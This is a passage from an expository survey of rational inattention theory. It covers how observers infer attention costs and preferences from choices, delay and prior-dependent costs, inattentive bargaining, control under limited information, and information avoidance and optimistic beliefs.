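Suppose the states are equally likely and attention costs 10 per nat. With only a and b available, perfect information would raise the expected payoff from 23 to 24, which is too little to justify looking, so the agent always takes a. Once c is available, it is worth finding out whether c yields 40, and the agent uses 0.54 bits. It now takes c 87% of the time when there are 49 red balls and b 93% of the time when there are 51, although it never took b when c was unavailable.

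Under random utility, adding c can make the agent choose b less often but never more often. Whatever the agent's tastes at a given moment, if b is the best of the three options, it was also the best of the original two. The same holds if the agent acts on a signal that doesn't change with the menu. The participants whom Dean and Neligh tested with a similar menu clearly broke this rule.

Inattention can imitate every random-utility model on any one menu, but it can break a law that they all obey when the menu changes, because w changes too. The extra utility of b is minus infinity with two options and 10 ln 0.53, or about −6.3, with three. An observer who explained this by tastes would have to say that adding c made the agent like b more. Fosgerau and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example, where adding a fourth option raises the third one's share from 29% to 51% under Shannon's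 cost and to 57% under a grouped cost.

### Bounds on the cost

When the observer knows the payoffs and the prior, choices put limits on the cost of attention. Suppose the agent uses information structure π₁ in problem A₁ and π₂ in A₂. Then

B(A₁, π₂) − B(A₁, π₁) ≤ K(π₂) − K(π₁) ≤ B(A₂, π₂) − B(A₂, π₁),

where B is expected utility before the cost K. The agent turned down π₂ in the first problem, so the extra cost must have been at least what it would have gained there. It accepted π₂ in the second, so the extra cost was at most the gain.

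For example, suppose an agent names one of two equally likely states correctly 60% of the time for a prize of 5, 70% for a prize of 10 and 80% for a prize of 20. Going from 60% to 70% costs between 0.5 and 1, and going from 70% to 80% costs between 1 and 2. Comparing 60% directly with 80% puts the total cost between 1 and 4, but adding the two steps narrows it to between 1.5 and 3. Longer chains of problems can tighten the bounds further.

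These are bounds on differences in cost. If ignoring everything has zero cost, then 60% accuracy costs at most 0.5, and 80% accuracy costs between 1.5 and 3.5. An information structure the agent never used has only a lower bound, because the agent may have been unable to use it.

### When payoffs and beliefs are unknown

An observer who doesn't know the payoffs can infer much less from choices. Suppose an agent is right 3/4 of the time for a prize of 10 and 2/3 of the time for a prize of 20. No additive attention cost can explain this if the agent prefers 20 to 10, but one can if it likes the smaller prize at least as much. Indifference to every outcome is consistent with any choices, so the observer has to exclude that case from the start.

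Some choices are inconsistent with the model even when the observer doesn't know the person's utilities. Suppose the prizes are an apple and an orange. If someone uses what they know to get the apple in one problem and the orange in another, the model can explain both choices only if they are indifferent between the two fruits. Dean notes that the two conditions for an additive cost still rule out some choices when the observer knows neither the utilities nor the prior, though the conditions are harder to check.

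A difference in beliefs can also have the same effect on choices as a difference in values, because expected utility multiplies each payoff by the probability of its state. Consider an agent that gives the first of two states a probability of 0.7 and earns 1 for naming either state correctly. A second agent thinks the states equally likely and earns 1.4 for naming the first correctly and 0.6 for naming the second. Both agents place the same value on every information structure. If the observer puts no restriction on the cost function, their choices of actions and information structures cannot be used to distinguish them. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling participants the probability of each state.

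### Knowing the cost but not the payoffs

An observer might instead know the cost function and want to learn the payoffs. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that for a single menu, any pattern of choices feasible under the cost function is arbitrarily close to one that is optimal for some payoffs. Knowing the cost function therefore rules out almost nothing. This result doesn't depend on indifference, because the nearby pattern can be the only optimal one for those payoffs if more informative structures always cost more and some mild further conditions hold.

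Across menus, a known cost is much more useful. Under Shannon's cost, rearranging the logit rule gives

U(y, x) − U(z, x) = λ ln [P(y | x)/P(y)] − λ ln [P(z | x)/P(z)].

The observer thus recovers the payoffs in each state up to a constant added to every action's payoff, which does not affect choice. If the agent's utility is the same in all menus, the payoff difference between any two actions in a given state must be too.

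Their example has three equally likely states and three actions, x, y and z. In the first state, the agent takes y twice as often as x, both when all three actions are available (2/5 against 1/5) and when only x and y are (2/3 against 1/3). Averaged over the states, the agent takes each available action equally often, so both menus imply that y is worth λ ln 2 more than x in the first state, where λ is the utility given up per nat of information. The other comparisons also match, so the data fit a constant λ. Any value of λ fits, because the unit of utility is unknown.

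These choices don't fit a cost equal to the square of mutual information. The marginal cost of information would then rise with the amount already used, which is 0.044 nats in the larger menu and 0.038 in the smaller. The choices would therefore imply a 16% stronger preference for y in the larger menu, so the observer can reject this cost without knowing any payoffs.

When there are many menus, Lipnowski and Ravid compare the implied differences around closed loops of menus that share actions. If one utility function fits all the menus, the differences around each loop sum to zero. Passing this test proves that such a function exists only if the agent uses every available action in every state. This condition often fails under Shannon's cost, because the agent may never consider some options.

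### Estimates from an online labour market

Outside the laboratory, researchers need variation that affects payoffs and variation that affects only attention. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, dated November 2026, shows how far these can go. A worker decides whether to take a task worth

α + δZ + Ω.

Here Z is the wage and Ω is how well the task suits the worker. The worker knows the distribution of Ω, but learning its value takes attention. The attention cost λ(X) depends on an observed feature X, such as the clarity of the description. The researcher never sees Ω and assumes no particular shape for its distribution or for λ.

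For a given X, the share of workers who take the task at each wage can be read as the distribution of a switch point, the wage at which a worker starts to accept. If information is free, switch points differ as much as workers' tastes do. When it is expensive, workers can't tell which tasks suit them, so they go mainly by the wage and their switch points bunch together. With the variance of Ω set to 1,

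δ²V + 2δλC = 1,

where V is the variance of the switch points and C is their covariance with the log odds of acceptance at those wages. The largest V across all values of X gives δ, and the equation then gives λ for each X. The average switch point gives α, and the rest of the switch points' distribution reveals the distribution of tastes.

The method assumes Shannon's cost and correct priors. It also requires that tastes be independent of both the wage and X, that wages vary continuously over a wide enough range, and that the price of information come arbitrarily close to zero for some values of X.

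The paper applies the model to data that Dube and co-authors collected from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Information costs are lowest, and close to zero, when a description specifies both what the worker must do and how much work there is. The table shows the model's predictions if costs were lower, with the elasticity measured over a doubling of rewards.

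| Cost of information | Average chance of taking a task | Wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
| Half as high | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

An observer who assumed that workers had full information would attribute the low acceptance rate entirely to dislike of the tasks. In this model, workers would still refuse most tasks if information were free, but they would accept about five times as many as they do now.

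That conclusion depends heavily on tastes being independent of how clear the description is. If vague descriptions tend to come with unpleasant tasks, and workers know it, the estimated attention cost will include some of their dislike of the tasks. With a limited number of description types, the method also requires assuming that the type with the lowest attention cost, which the data can identify, has a cost of exactly zero.

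Other estimators the paper reviews rely on different assumptions. Brown and Jeon specify the shape of tastes and the cost function to study demand for insurance. Joo uses retail promotions that inform shoppers without changing how much they enjoy the product.

People's responses to information are risky evidence about their preferences. Conlon (2025) gave participants known preferences over options with several attributes in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, and found that they reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling people the value of an attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. A researcher who attributed the stronger response to a change in beliefs would infer the wrong preferences.

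### An agent of unknown rationality

All these methods assume the agent does the best it can given its costs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. Their motivating case is a program that learns what people want by watching them. The observer already knows the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, and tries to split it into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases.

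Every reward function fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. More observation can't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. Whatever the program does for the person, some reward function that fits would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that this preference favours absurd answers. Three pairs are almost as short as any that fit:

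- a person who wants nothing, with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour;
- a person whose only reward is for doing exactly what they do, and who pursues it perfectly;
- a person who is penalised for doing exactly what they do, and who always picks the worst action.

Some pairs of a reward and a planner that fit the observed choices take only a few simple steps to build from the policy. Every pair that fits must already contain the policy, so these pairs are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language makes those steps short. Reversing both the true reward and the true planner also gives a pair about as simple as the true one, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

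They argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex. A realistic planner has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what behaviour is reasonable or which values are likely, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions.

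Rational inattention makes several assumptions that limit how observed choices can be explained. It assumes that the agent chooses the best action given what it knows, which rules out an agent who always picks the worst one. If information always has some cost, it also rules out an agent who wants nothing as an explanation for choices that vary with the state, because that agent would never learn enough for its choices to vary in this way.

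It is harder to rule out that a person is rewarded for doing exactly what they do. Lipnowski and Ravid's result for a single menu is a version of this case, since almost any choices are close to optimal for some payoffs. The policy already includes behaviour in every menu, so testing more menus helps only if the observer also assumes that utility and the cost function stay the same across menus. In an experiment with money prizes, the observer also relies heavily on the assumption that people prefer more money to less.

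An observer can then mistake an error that the theory leaves out for a value or an attention cost. If someone ignores a danger because they badly underestimate it, an observer who assumes a correct prior will think either that they don't mind the danger or that watching for it has a high attention cost. Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether one could explain such errors as good uses of limited computation in the environment where people evolved. They expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, and they reject that assumption.

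## Costs that cannot simply be subtracted

Nearly every method in the previous section subtracts the cost of attention from expected utility. This subtraction can be wrong even for an agent whose values never change, and the simplest reason is that thinking takes time.

### Thinking that delays the reward

Suppose an agent can act at once and expect a payoff of 0.5, or look first and expect 0.9. Looking delays the payoff, which multiplies its value to the agent by 0.8. Looking is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent looks.

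If every payoff rises by 2, acting at once is worth 2.5 and looking is worth 2.9 × 0.8 = 2.32, so the agent stops looking. The information would improve its decision by as much as before, but looking would also delay the extra 2. The agent stops looking once the added amount exceeds 1.1.

With an additive cost, the added 2 does not change the agent's choice. If looking costs 0.18, it is worth 0.72 before the 2 is added and 2.72 after, which is 0.22 more than acting at once in both cases. The delay does affect the choice, because it postpones the whole payoff, including the extra 2. If the agent received the extra 2 immediately whatever it did, it would go on looking. In every case the agent has the same values, preferring more to less and sooner to later.

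*Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020) shows which choices are consistent with costs of this kind, even when the observer doesn't know how long the agent waited. It covers multiplicative costs, fixed limits on what the agent can learn, and a general form in which payoffs and information need not be separable.

If all expected payoffs are positive, taking logarithms turns a multiplicative cost into an additive one. Let B be the expected payoff with a given information structure, and let β be that structure's delay factor. Then ln(βB) = ln B − (−ln β), so the agent acts as if it subtracted a cost of −ln β from the logarithm of its expected payoff. Caplin and Dean's cycle condition therefore still applies, with products in place of sums.

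No additive cost can explain the choices of the earlier agent, which chooses correctly 3/4 of the time for a prize of 10 and 2/3 of the time for a prize of 20. Its expected payoffs are 7 1/2 and 13 1/3, with a product of 100. Swapping the two accuracies would give 6 2/3 and 15, whose product is also 100. A delay can therefore explain these choices, but only if the agent is exactly indifferent between the two accuracies in both problems.

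Even the general form rules out some choices, as long as the agent prefers a higher payoff from the same information structure. Suppose an agent uses a different structure in each of two problems and earns 5 in both, but would earn 6 in both if it swapped the structures. Its choices then imply that it likes the first structure with a payoff of 5 at least as much as the second with 6, and the second with 5 at least as much as the first with 6. These can't both be true, because the agent prefers 6 to 5 with either structure.

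### Raising payoffs and multiplying them

Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2020), in *Costly Subjective Learning*, look for the same difference in choices between menus. Their agent can invest in either of two projects, each paying 100 in one of two equally likely states and nothing in the other. Choosing blindly is worth 50, but the agent values the choice at 60 because it can investigate first. If both projects pay an extra amount m in every state, an agent with an additive cost values the choice at 60 + m. An agent that has to wait values it between 50 + m and 60 + m.

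Multiplying payoffs has the opposite effect. If every payoff in the opening example rises tenfold, looking is worth 7.2 and acting at once is worth 5. This doesn't change the comparison for an agent whose only cost is delay, but it gives an agent with an additive cost more reason to look.

| Type of cost | Adding the same amount to every payoff | Multiplying every payoff by the same factor above 1 |
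|---|---|---|
| Additive | No change | More attention |
| Delay | Less attention | No change |
| Fixed limit | No change | No change |

The zero point of utility matters when the cost is a delay. An additive model treats utilities of 0 and 1 exactly like utilities of 2 and 3, but a delay takes twenty per cent of each utility. A delay would also shrink losses, so an agent facing a loss might simply try to postpone it. To keep information costly in such cases, Higashi and colleagues have it multiply expected losses by a factor of at least 1.

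The size of the payoff can determine how long an investigation lasts. Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2018), in *Information Acquisition with Subjective Waiting Costs*, adapt a model by Cukierman of an investor who studies a project before choosing its scale. Suppose the project's quality is normal with mean μ and variance 1, the investor loses the distance between quality and scale, and each period brings a signal with noise of variance 1. After t periods, the expected payoff is about

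μ − 0.80/√(1 + t).

If each period has an additive cost of 0.05, the investor studies the project for about three periods whatever μ is. If each period instead reduces the payoff by about 5%, the investor studies it for 4.3 periods when μ is 1, 2.0 when μ is 2, and not at all when μ is 10. Under either cost, the investor studies the project longer when more uncertain about it.

Experiments that vary the prize for a correct answer can distinguish some of these costs. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalyse several of them to test for a fixed limit, which implies the same accuracy at every prize. People did better for larger prizes when they judged the colours of balls, picked out the most common shape or counted balls, but did not clearly do better when they judged an angle. The results also count against a pure delay, which implies the same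 accuracy at every prize because a wrong answer earns nothing and a larger prize just multiplies the payoffs.

Looking may also delay the rest of a participant's day, though, and the value of the day doesn't depend on the prize, so the loss from that delay is additive. In general, subtracting a fixed cost of time is a good approximation when the value of what is delayed is large and stays the same across the decisions being compared.

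When the effective cost depends on the payoff, an agent may even prefer to learn late which menu it will face. Learning early normally helps, because the agent can look for the information that menu requires. But *Costly subjective learning* (Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka, 2025) shows that the preference can reverse if the effective cost rises ever faster with the benefit of information. Suppose information is more useful for one menu than for another. An agent that gathers it before knowing the menu has an expected benefit between the two. The cost at this middle value is less than the average of the costs for the two menus, and the saving can outweigh the loss from having information less suited to the menu.

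### A price list for experiments

Shannon's cost for a signal depends on what the agent already expects, whereas a laboratory charges the same for a test whatever the customer expects it to show. The table gives the cost of a signal that is right 80% of the time, for different priors on one of two states.

| Prior probability | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.105 |
| 99% | 0.012 |
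| 99.9% | 0.001 |

*Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that in many cases of interest, costs that depend on the agent's posteriors can't come from a fixed price for each experiment. Shannon's cost is one example. As the agent grows certain of one state, the Shannon cost of any given experiment falls to zero. A fixed price doesn't change with the agent's beliefs, so it would have to be zero for every experiment, which would make all information free.

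The proof has to allow for several experiments leading to the same posteriors, in which case the agent would choose the one with the lowest cost. If two experiments give the same distribution of posteriors from one prior that rules out no state, they do so from every such prior. The lowest cost is therefore the same whatever the agent believes.

The result covers every uniformly posterior-separable cost that has an upper limit. The log-likelihood-ratio cost is unaffected, because Pomatto and colleagues defined it as a cost assigned to each experiment.

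Whether this counts against Shannon's cost depends on what the cost represents. Someone who reads a report that almost always says "no change" can give that message a very short code, so reading an expected message can plausibly take little effort, provided the code is revised whenever expectations change. The cost of a test drill for oil, however, doesn't depend on what the driller expects to find. Denti and colleagues argue that costs that don't vary with expectations can describe the effort of reading too, but they leave the question to experiments. The two approaches hardly differ for one agent with one fixed prior.

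Their repair is to calculate the Shannon cost as if the agent always held the same reference prior, such as equal probabilities. The 80% signal then costs 0.278 bits whatever the agent believes. The working paper of the same title, by Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021), derives a new logit rule from this cost. If g(x) is the agent's actual prior and g*(x) the reference prior, then

P(y | x) = P*(y) e^(U(y, x)g(x)/[λg*(x)]) / Σ P*(z) e^(U(z, x)g(x)/[λg*(x)]),

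where the sum runs over all actions z and P*(y) is the average probability of action y under the reference prior.

 The agent behaves like a Shannon agent that holds the reference prior and whose payoffs in each state are multiplied by g(x)/g*(x).

The agent therefore attends more to likely states, even when the payoffs are the same. This fits Shaw and Shaw's experiment, in which people identified letters better at positions where letters appeared more often. The agent also becomes much less watchful for rare events. With attention priced at 1 per nat, the agent that can pay 1 to avoid a disaster costing 10 watches for any risk above about 1 in 12,800 under Shannon's cost, but ignores any risk below about 3.4% when disaster and safety have equal reference probabilities.

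The reference prior has no obvious source, and a prior that gives every state equal probability depends on how the economist lists the states. Listing nine equally likely kinds of safety instead of one lowers the threshold from 3.4% to about 2.2%, though the agent's situation is the same.

### Sampling one step at a time

Defenders of prior-dependent costs can reply that people usually gather evidence in steps, and an agent that is already fairly sure may need fewer steps. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* describes two models of this stepwise process, one by Hébert and Woodford and one by Morris and Strack, that lead to the same choices as a single decision with a posterior-separable cost.

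 The equivalence, as the 2019 paper notes, holds only for particular forms of the cost.

Denti and colleagues agree that running experiments in steps can make the cost depend on the prior. In their example, one experiment is free and every experiment that isn't a garbling of it costs 1. The free experiment always gives a negative result in state 0, and is equally likely to give a positive or negative result in state 1. An agent that wants to know the state runs it first. A positive result shows that the state is 1, and after a negative result the agent runs a conclusive test at a cost of 1. If state 1 has probability π, the expected cost is 1 − π/2. This varies with the prior even though the cost of each experiment is fixed, but it never falls below 1/2.

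If each step costs the expected fall in entropy from the agent's current belief, the steps add up to exactly the Shannon cost of the whole. Denti and colleagues object that this is circular, because it assumes the dependence on beliefs that the theory was supposed to explain. They prove for two states that if the cost of each step depends only on the experiment, no sequence of steps, however long, produces a cost that vanishes near certainty, as Shannon's does, unless all information has zero cost. The proof assumes that more informative results never cost less and that the cost has no sudden downward jumps of a certain kind.

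Morris and Strack's own model has fixed prices. Its agent watches a noisy signal and incurs a cost for the time it spends watching. Reaching the posteriors that the 80% signal produces then has the same expected cost from every prior, and reaching certainty has an infinite cost.

### A buyer who must read the offer

In a game, one player's prior is a belief about what another player will do, so a prior-dependent cost depends on the other player's strategy. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2020) studies a seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The offer might be a long contract with many extra charges, and the buyer incurs a Shannon cost to learn about it and the product's quality. Denti and colleagues simplify the game by letting both players know what the product is worth.

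Suppose it is worth 30 to the buyer. If she could see the price without effort, the seller would charge 30 and she would accept. With a Shannon cost, any price up to 30 can be an equilibrium. Take a price of 20:

1. The buyer is certain that the seller will charge 20.
2. She plans to read the contract perfectly, buy if the price is 20 and refuse if it is anything else.
3. Her plan costs nothing. She expects to see 20 every time, so by her own reckoning reading can't reduce her uncertainty.
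4. The seller can sell only at 20, so the seller charges 20 and her expectation is correct.

The buyer can reasonably refuse a price of 25, even though the good is worth 30, because she learns from her signal only that the price isn't 20. She never expected that signal, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe after it, and she may assume the worst. Checking adds nothing to the Shannon cost, which averages over what she expects to happen and so gives no weight to an offer she considers impossible.

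This makes the bargaining a psychological game, in which a player's payoff depends on beliefs as well as on what the players do. In an ordinary game, the buyer's expected payoff from a plan is the average of its payoffs against each offer. Here, a plan that distinguishes an offer of 20 from one of 30 requires no attention if she is sure which she will get, but requires one bit if she thinks the two are equally likely. No table of payoffs for each plan and offer can represent this. She still cares only about the good, the money and her effort, but her effort depends on what she expects.

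### What each repair predicts

Ravid keeps the Shannon cost and requires the buyer's plan to remain optimal when the seller makes every possible offer with at least a tiny probability. As an offer becomes less likely, the benefit and cost of noticing it shrink together, so the buyer responds to each offer by the logit rule and no longer refuses good offers just because they are unexpected.

If the buyer expected a price below 30, she would always buy, and the seller would raise the price. If she expected a price above 30, she would never buy. In an equilibrium with trade, the price is therefore exactly 30, where she is indifferent. Let q be the probability that she buys. Under the logit rule, a small rise in the price lowers q at a rate of q(1 − q)/λ. The seller has no reason to change the price when the gain from charging more equals the loss from selling less often:

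q = 30q(1 − q)/λ, so q = 1 − λ/30.

If λ is 6 per nat, the sale goes through 80% of the time. If λ is 30 or more, there is no trade. In Ravid's full game, where quality is also uncertain, the buyer overpays for poor goods, underpays for good ones and gains overall when the attention cost λ is low enough for trade.

Denti and colleagues replace the Shannon cost with a list of costs for different ways of reading, in which only uninformative reading is free. Again, trade can't be certain. If it were, the buyer would always buy without reading, to save effort, and the seller would then charge the highest possible price. If there is any trade, the seller must sometimes charge more than 30, or the buyer would have no reason to read. The seller must also sometimes charge less, or she would have nothing to gain.

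With possible prices of 20, 30 and 60, λ = 6 and a cost based on equal reference probabilities, one equilibrium is as follows.

| Price | How often the seller charges it | How often the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 30 | 56% | 60% |
| 60 | 8% | 30% |

The seller earns 18 on average at each price, so the seller is willing to vary the price. The buyer gains about 2.5 before the cost of reading and 1.7 after it. Many other equilibria exist, including some without trade, so this repair predicts the general pattern more firmly than it predicts the exact numbers.

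Both repairs predict that inattention prevents some sales, but their predictions about prices differ when the good's value is known. Ravid's repair leads to a single price that leaves the buyer with no gain. The price list leads to varying prices and a gain for the buyer, without any assumption about tiny mistakes or any particular formula for the cost.

The cost of attention is also a poor measure of how inattention affects the buyer, because the seller reacts. Free information never harms an agent acting alone. But in Ravid (2018), *Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, where the seller makes repeated offers, telling the buyer the product's quality leaves her worse off and makes trade less efficient.

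### Estimating and acting over time

An agent that acts repeatedly can also affect its own later need for information. Suppose it wants to keep a quantity x close to zero and loses x² each period. In every period x doubles, the agent adds a correction u, and a random shock of variance 1 arrives:

next x = 2x + u + shock.

If the agent knows x exactly, it chooses u = −2x and loses an average of 1 per period, all from the shock. If it has only an estimate of x, it can choose −2 times the estimate. The next x is then twice the estimation error plus the shock, so the average loss is 1 + 4v, where v is the variance of the error.

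The agent knows its own corrections, so they add nothing to its uncertainty. It can therefore design estimation and control separately. It uses its bits to make the estimate as accurate as possible, then acts as if the estimate were true, which engineers call certainty equivalence. Tatikonda, Sahai and Mitter gave conditions in 2004 under which this is optimal for linear systems with quadratic losses and a limited communication channel. The loss then splits, as it does here, into the loss under full knowledge and a term for limited information.

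Even when that split holds, the information term can be infinite. Each doubling of x multiplies the error variance by four, and each bit divides it by four. The average loss is 1.33 with two bits per period and 2 with 1.5 bits. With one bit or less, the error grows without limit whatever corrections the agent makes.

The split depends on the agent remembering its past observations and actions. Shafieepoorfard's (2014) thesis, *Rational Inattention in Control of Markov Chains*, studies a controller that acts only on its latest observation, which can carry limited information about the current state. Its corrections then affect how accurately it can observe, because a firmer correction keeps x within a narrower range, which the same number of bits can describe more precisely.

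The thesis shows that certainty equivalence is not optimal for this controller when information is very scarce. For example, suppose x keeps 95% of its value each period, the shock has variance 1 and the agent loses x² + u². With full knowledge, the agent's best correction is −0.58x. The table compares that rule, applied to the agent's estimate of x, with the best rule of the same linear form.

| Bits per period | Best correction per unit of estimated x | Average loss, best rule | Average loss, certainty equivalence |
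|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.79 | 5.12 | 5.31 |
| 1 | −0.62 | 1.860 | 1.865 |
| Unlimited | −0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

An agent that will barely see x next period should correct it more firmly now, because it can't count on correcting it later. Yet the loss from designing the two parts separately is under 4% even at a tenth of a bit, and negligible at one bit. Shafieepoorfard also finds that certainty equivalence keeps the system stable at any capacity if x would settle down without control. If x would grow without control, the thesis gives a capacity sufficient for stability.

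When losses aren't quadratic, even an agent with memory can't choose its actions separately from the accuracy of its estimates. Sims's saver would consume half her wealth if she knew it. When she has only an estimate, how much she should consume also depends on how accurate the estimate is, because overspending hurts her more than underspending by the same amount.

The agent also cannot separate the cost of attention from the payoff of its actions when those actions determine how much there is to notice. A driver who slows down in fog arrives later but has less to notice each second, and her best speed depends on how much she can take in.

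## Values that depend on the agent's model

The driver in fog wants to arrive soon and unhurt, however she models the road. The cost-term approach requires values like hers, which don't depend on her model, because an agent has to know what it wants before it can work out how much detail is worth including. But people also care about what they believe. They can only state their values in terms they already have, and their goals may change after they have decided what to remember.

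### When free information has negative value

Free information never has negative value to an agent that cares only about outcomes, because the agent can ignore any signal it has no use for. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility to people who have feelings about the future while they wait for it, so that utility depends on what they expect as well as on what happens to them.

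Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, gives a small version. A person may or may not develop an incurable disease in ten years' time. Let p be the probability they give to staying healthy. Their utility is αp + (1 − α) if they do stay healthy and βp if they don't, so α and β measure how much hope during the wait counts in each case. Averaged over the two outcomes, their expected utility is

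F(p) = Δp² + (1 − Δ)p, where Δ = α − β.

Suppose p is 0.5, α is 0.2 and β is 0.6. The person can take a free test that shows for certain whether they will get the disease.

| | Utility if healthy | Utility if ill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Test | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The test provides one bit and has a value of −0.1, so this person would give up as much as 0.1 in utility to avoid it. In general, a signal that is equally likely to raise or lower p by δ changes expected utility by Δδ². The value is negative here because the test reduces hope among people who will fall ill, and with these numbers hope matters more to them than to the people who will stay healthy, whose hope it increases.

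If hope counted equally in both cases, Δ would be zero and the person wouldn't care whether they took the test. Caplin thinks equal weights are more natural, since the wait and the outcome come at different times. He therefore offers another reading of F, in which feelings don't change in proportion to beliefs. For example, many people can tolerate average odds but not certain bad news.

The benefit of better decisions can outweigh the dread. Suppose an early diagnosis allows a treatment that adds t to the utility of someone who falls ill. The test is then worth t/2 − 0.1, and the person takes it if t is above 0.2. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a study by Yaniv and co-authors that fits this. In the study, 33% to 47% of people were willing to take a test when no treatment was available, compared with 80% to 93% when there was one.

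### Dread as a cost of information

One could try to keep the usual approach by counting dread as part of the cost of attention. In the example, the loss is 0.4 times the expected rise in p², which has the same form as the uniformly posterior-separable costs that economists already subtract.

But dread usually depends on how serious the disease is, unlike the effort of reading a test result. If every utility in the example doubled, the loss from the test would double too, so the cost depends on the payoffs and separation fails. A treatment can also make the diagnosis less frightening, so the actions available to the person may affect the cost as well.

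Golman and colleagues call information avoidance active if people know the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. They exclude rational inattention because attention always has other uses. The two can be hard to tell apart because Caplin and Dean's tests on ordinary choices can't reveal that someone would rather not know.

Offering people money to accept information can reveal that they would rather not know it. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which participants could learn whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Reading one result takes no more attention than reading the other, so effort can't explain the difference.

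Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Sullivan and co-authors surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never returned for the result. Of these, 23% (about 4% of everyone tested) gave fear of the result as a reason, although treatment prolongs life and makes transmission less likely. The others who didn't return may have found the trip inconvenient.

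People also look at information for pleasure. Investors were more likely to check their accounts several times over a weekend when the stock market had risen. The market was closed, so every check after the first provided zero bits, and no charge per bit, positive or negative, can explain the repeated checks.

The theory of anticipatory feelings has its own difficulties. If utility is concave in beliefs, people should avoid all information they can't use, yet participants in an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter paid for information that couldn't affect their decision. Another problem, which Eliaz and Spiegler point out, is that in such models a person's prior doesn't affect whether they dislike information. In Caplin's example, that depends only on the sign of Δ. But women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing.

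People may also be wrong about how bad news will affect them. Smith and co-authors followed patients for six months after bowel surgery. Patients whose operations were irreversible became happier, until they were about as happy as the general population, while those whose operations might one day be reversed became less and less happy. Someone who avoids bad news to protect their happiness may therefore be making a mistake by their own standards.

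### Beliefs chosen for how they feel

Avoiding information leaves a person's prior intact, but in *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) let feelings determine the prior itself. A person in their model chooses the best actions given her beliefs. Those beliefs are the ones that maximise her average well-being over her life, including the pleasure of looking forward to things and the losses from acting on false expectations.

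These beliefs are nearly always somewhat optimistic, because a small bias does almost no harm. Suppose that overestimating the chance of success by b adds 0.2b to a person's enjoyment but loses her b² through worse decisions. A bias of 0.01 gains 0.002 and loses only 0.0001. The best bias is 0.1, which gains 0.02 and loses 0.01. If mistakes did ten times as much harm, the best bias would fall to 0.01.

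Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that the process is unconscious, because a person who knew about the bias could correct for it. They suggest that people start with optimistic beliefs and use scarce mental effort to restrain their optimism when a lot is at stake.

Rational inattention theory takes the agent's prior as given, then derives what the agent attends to. Here the prior depends on the payoffs, so it can't be fixed first. An optimist also looks less carefully for trouble, like the earlier agent that underestimated the risk of disaster.

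Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, a hereditary condition that shortens life. A genetic test predicts it perfectly at little economic cost, but few people take it before they have symptoms. Those who haven't taken it are optimistic about their health and make decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the disease, while people who know they have it decide differently.

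Dread of the result can't explain all of this, because someone who only avoided the test would still plan for the risk. The retirement decisions suggest that beliefs are biased as well, though they don't show that the bias improves anyone's well-being. Testing also becomes more common as the risk rises, the opposite of the pattern among women with breast cancer symptoms. Neither theory yet explains when a higher risk makes people seek information rather than avoid it.

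### Distinctions the agent has not made

Even an agent with no feelings about its beliefs may be unable to state its values before it chooses a model. Suppose a shopper can tell red wine from white but can't tell red grape varieties apart. She expects a value of 5 from each of two bottles of red made from different grapes.

An agent who can't tell two red wine grapes apart values "red wine" at 5. If she would actually value one grape at 8 and the other at 2, learning to tell them apart is worth 3. If she would value both at 5, it is worth nothing. Her utility covers only the distinctions she already makes, so her valuation of "red wine" is 5 in both cases, and she can't use it to decide whether the finer distinction is worth learning. That depends on how much she would like each grape, which she can't say until she can tell them apart.

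Leonard Savage saw a related problem in his own theory of expected utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted the grand world, a description that leaves nothing out, with the small worlds people use to make decisions. An outcome in a small world, such as owning a convertible, is a gamble in the grand world, because the owner might enjoy the car for years or lose it to a thief in a week.

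A small world can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be hot or cold, and an agent can bet on either to win an ice cream. An ice cream is worth 3 on a hot day and 1 on a cold one, but the agent's model treats both as the same outcome. The agent's bets are then consistent, but they look like those of someone who thinks hot weather has a probability of 3/4. That probability implies that learning the weather takes 0.81 bits, when it actually takes 1.

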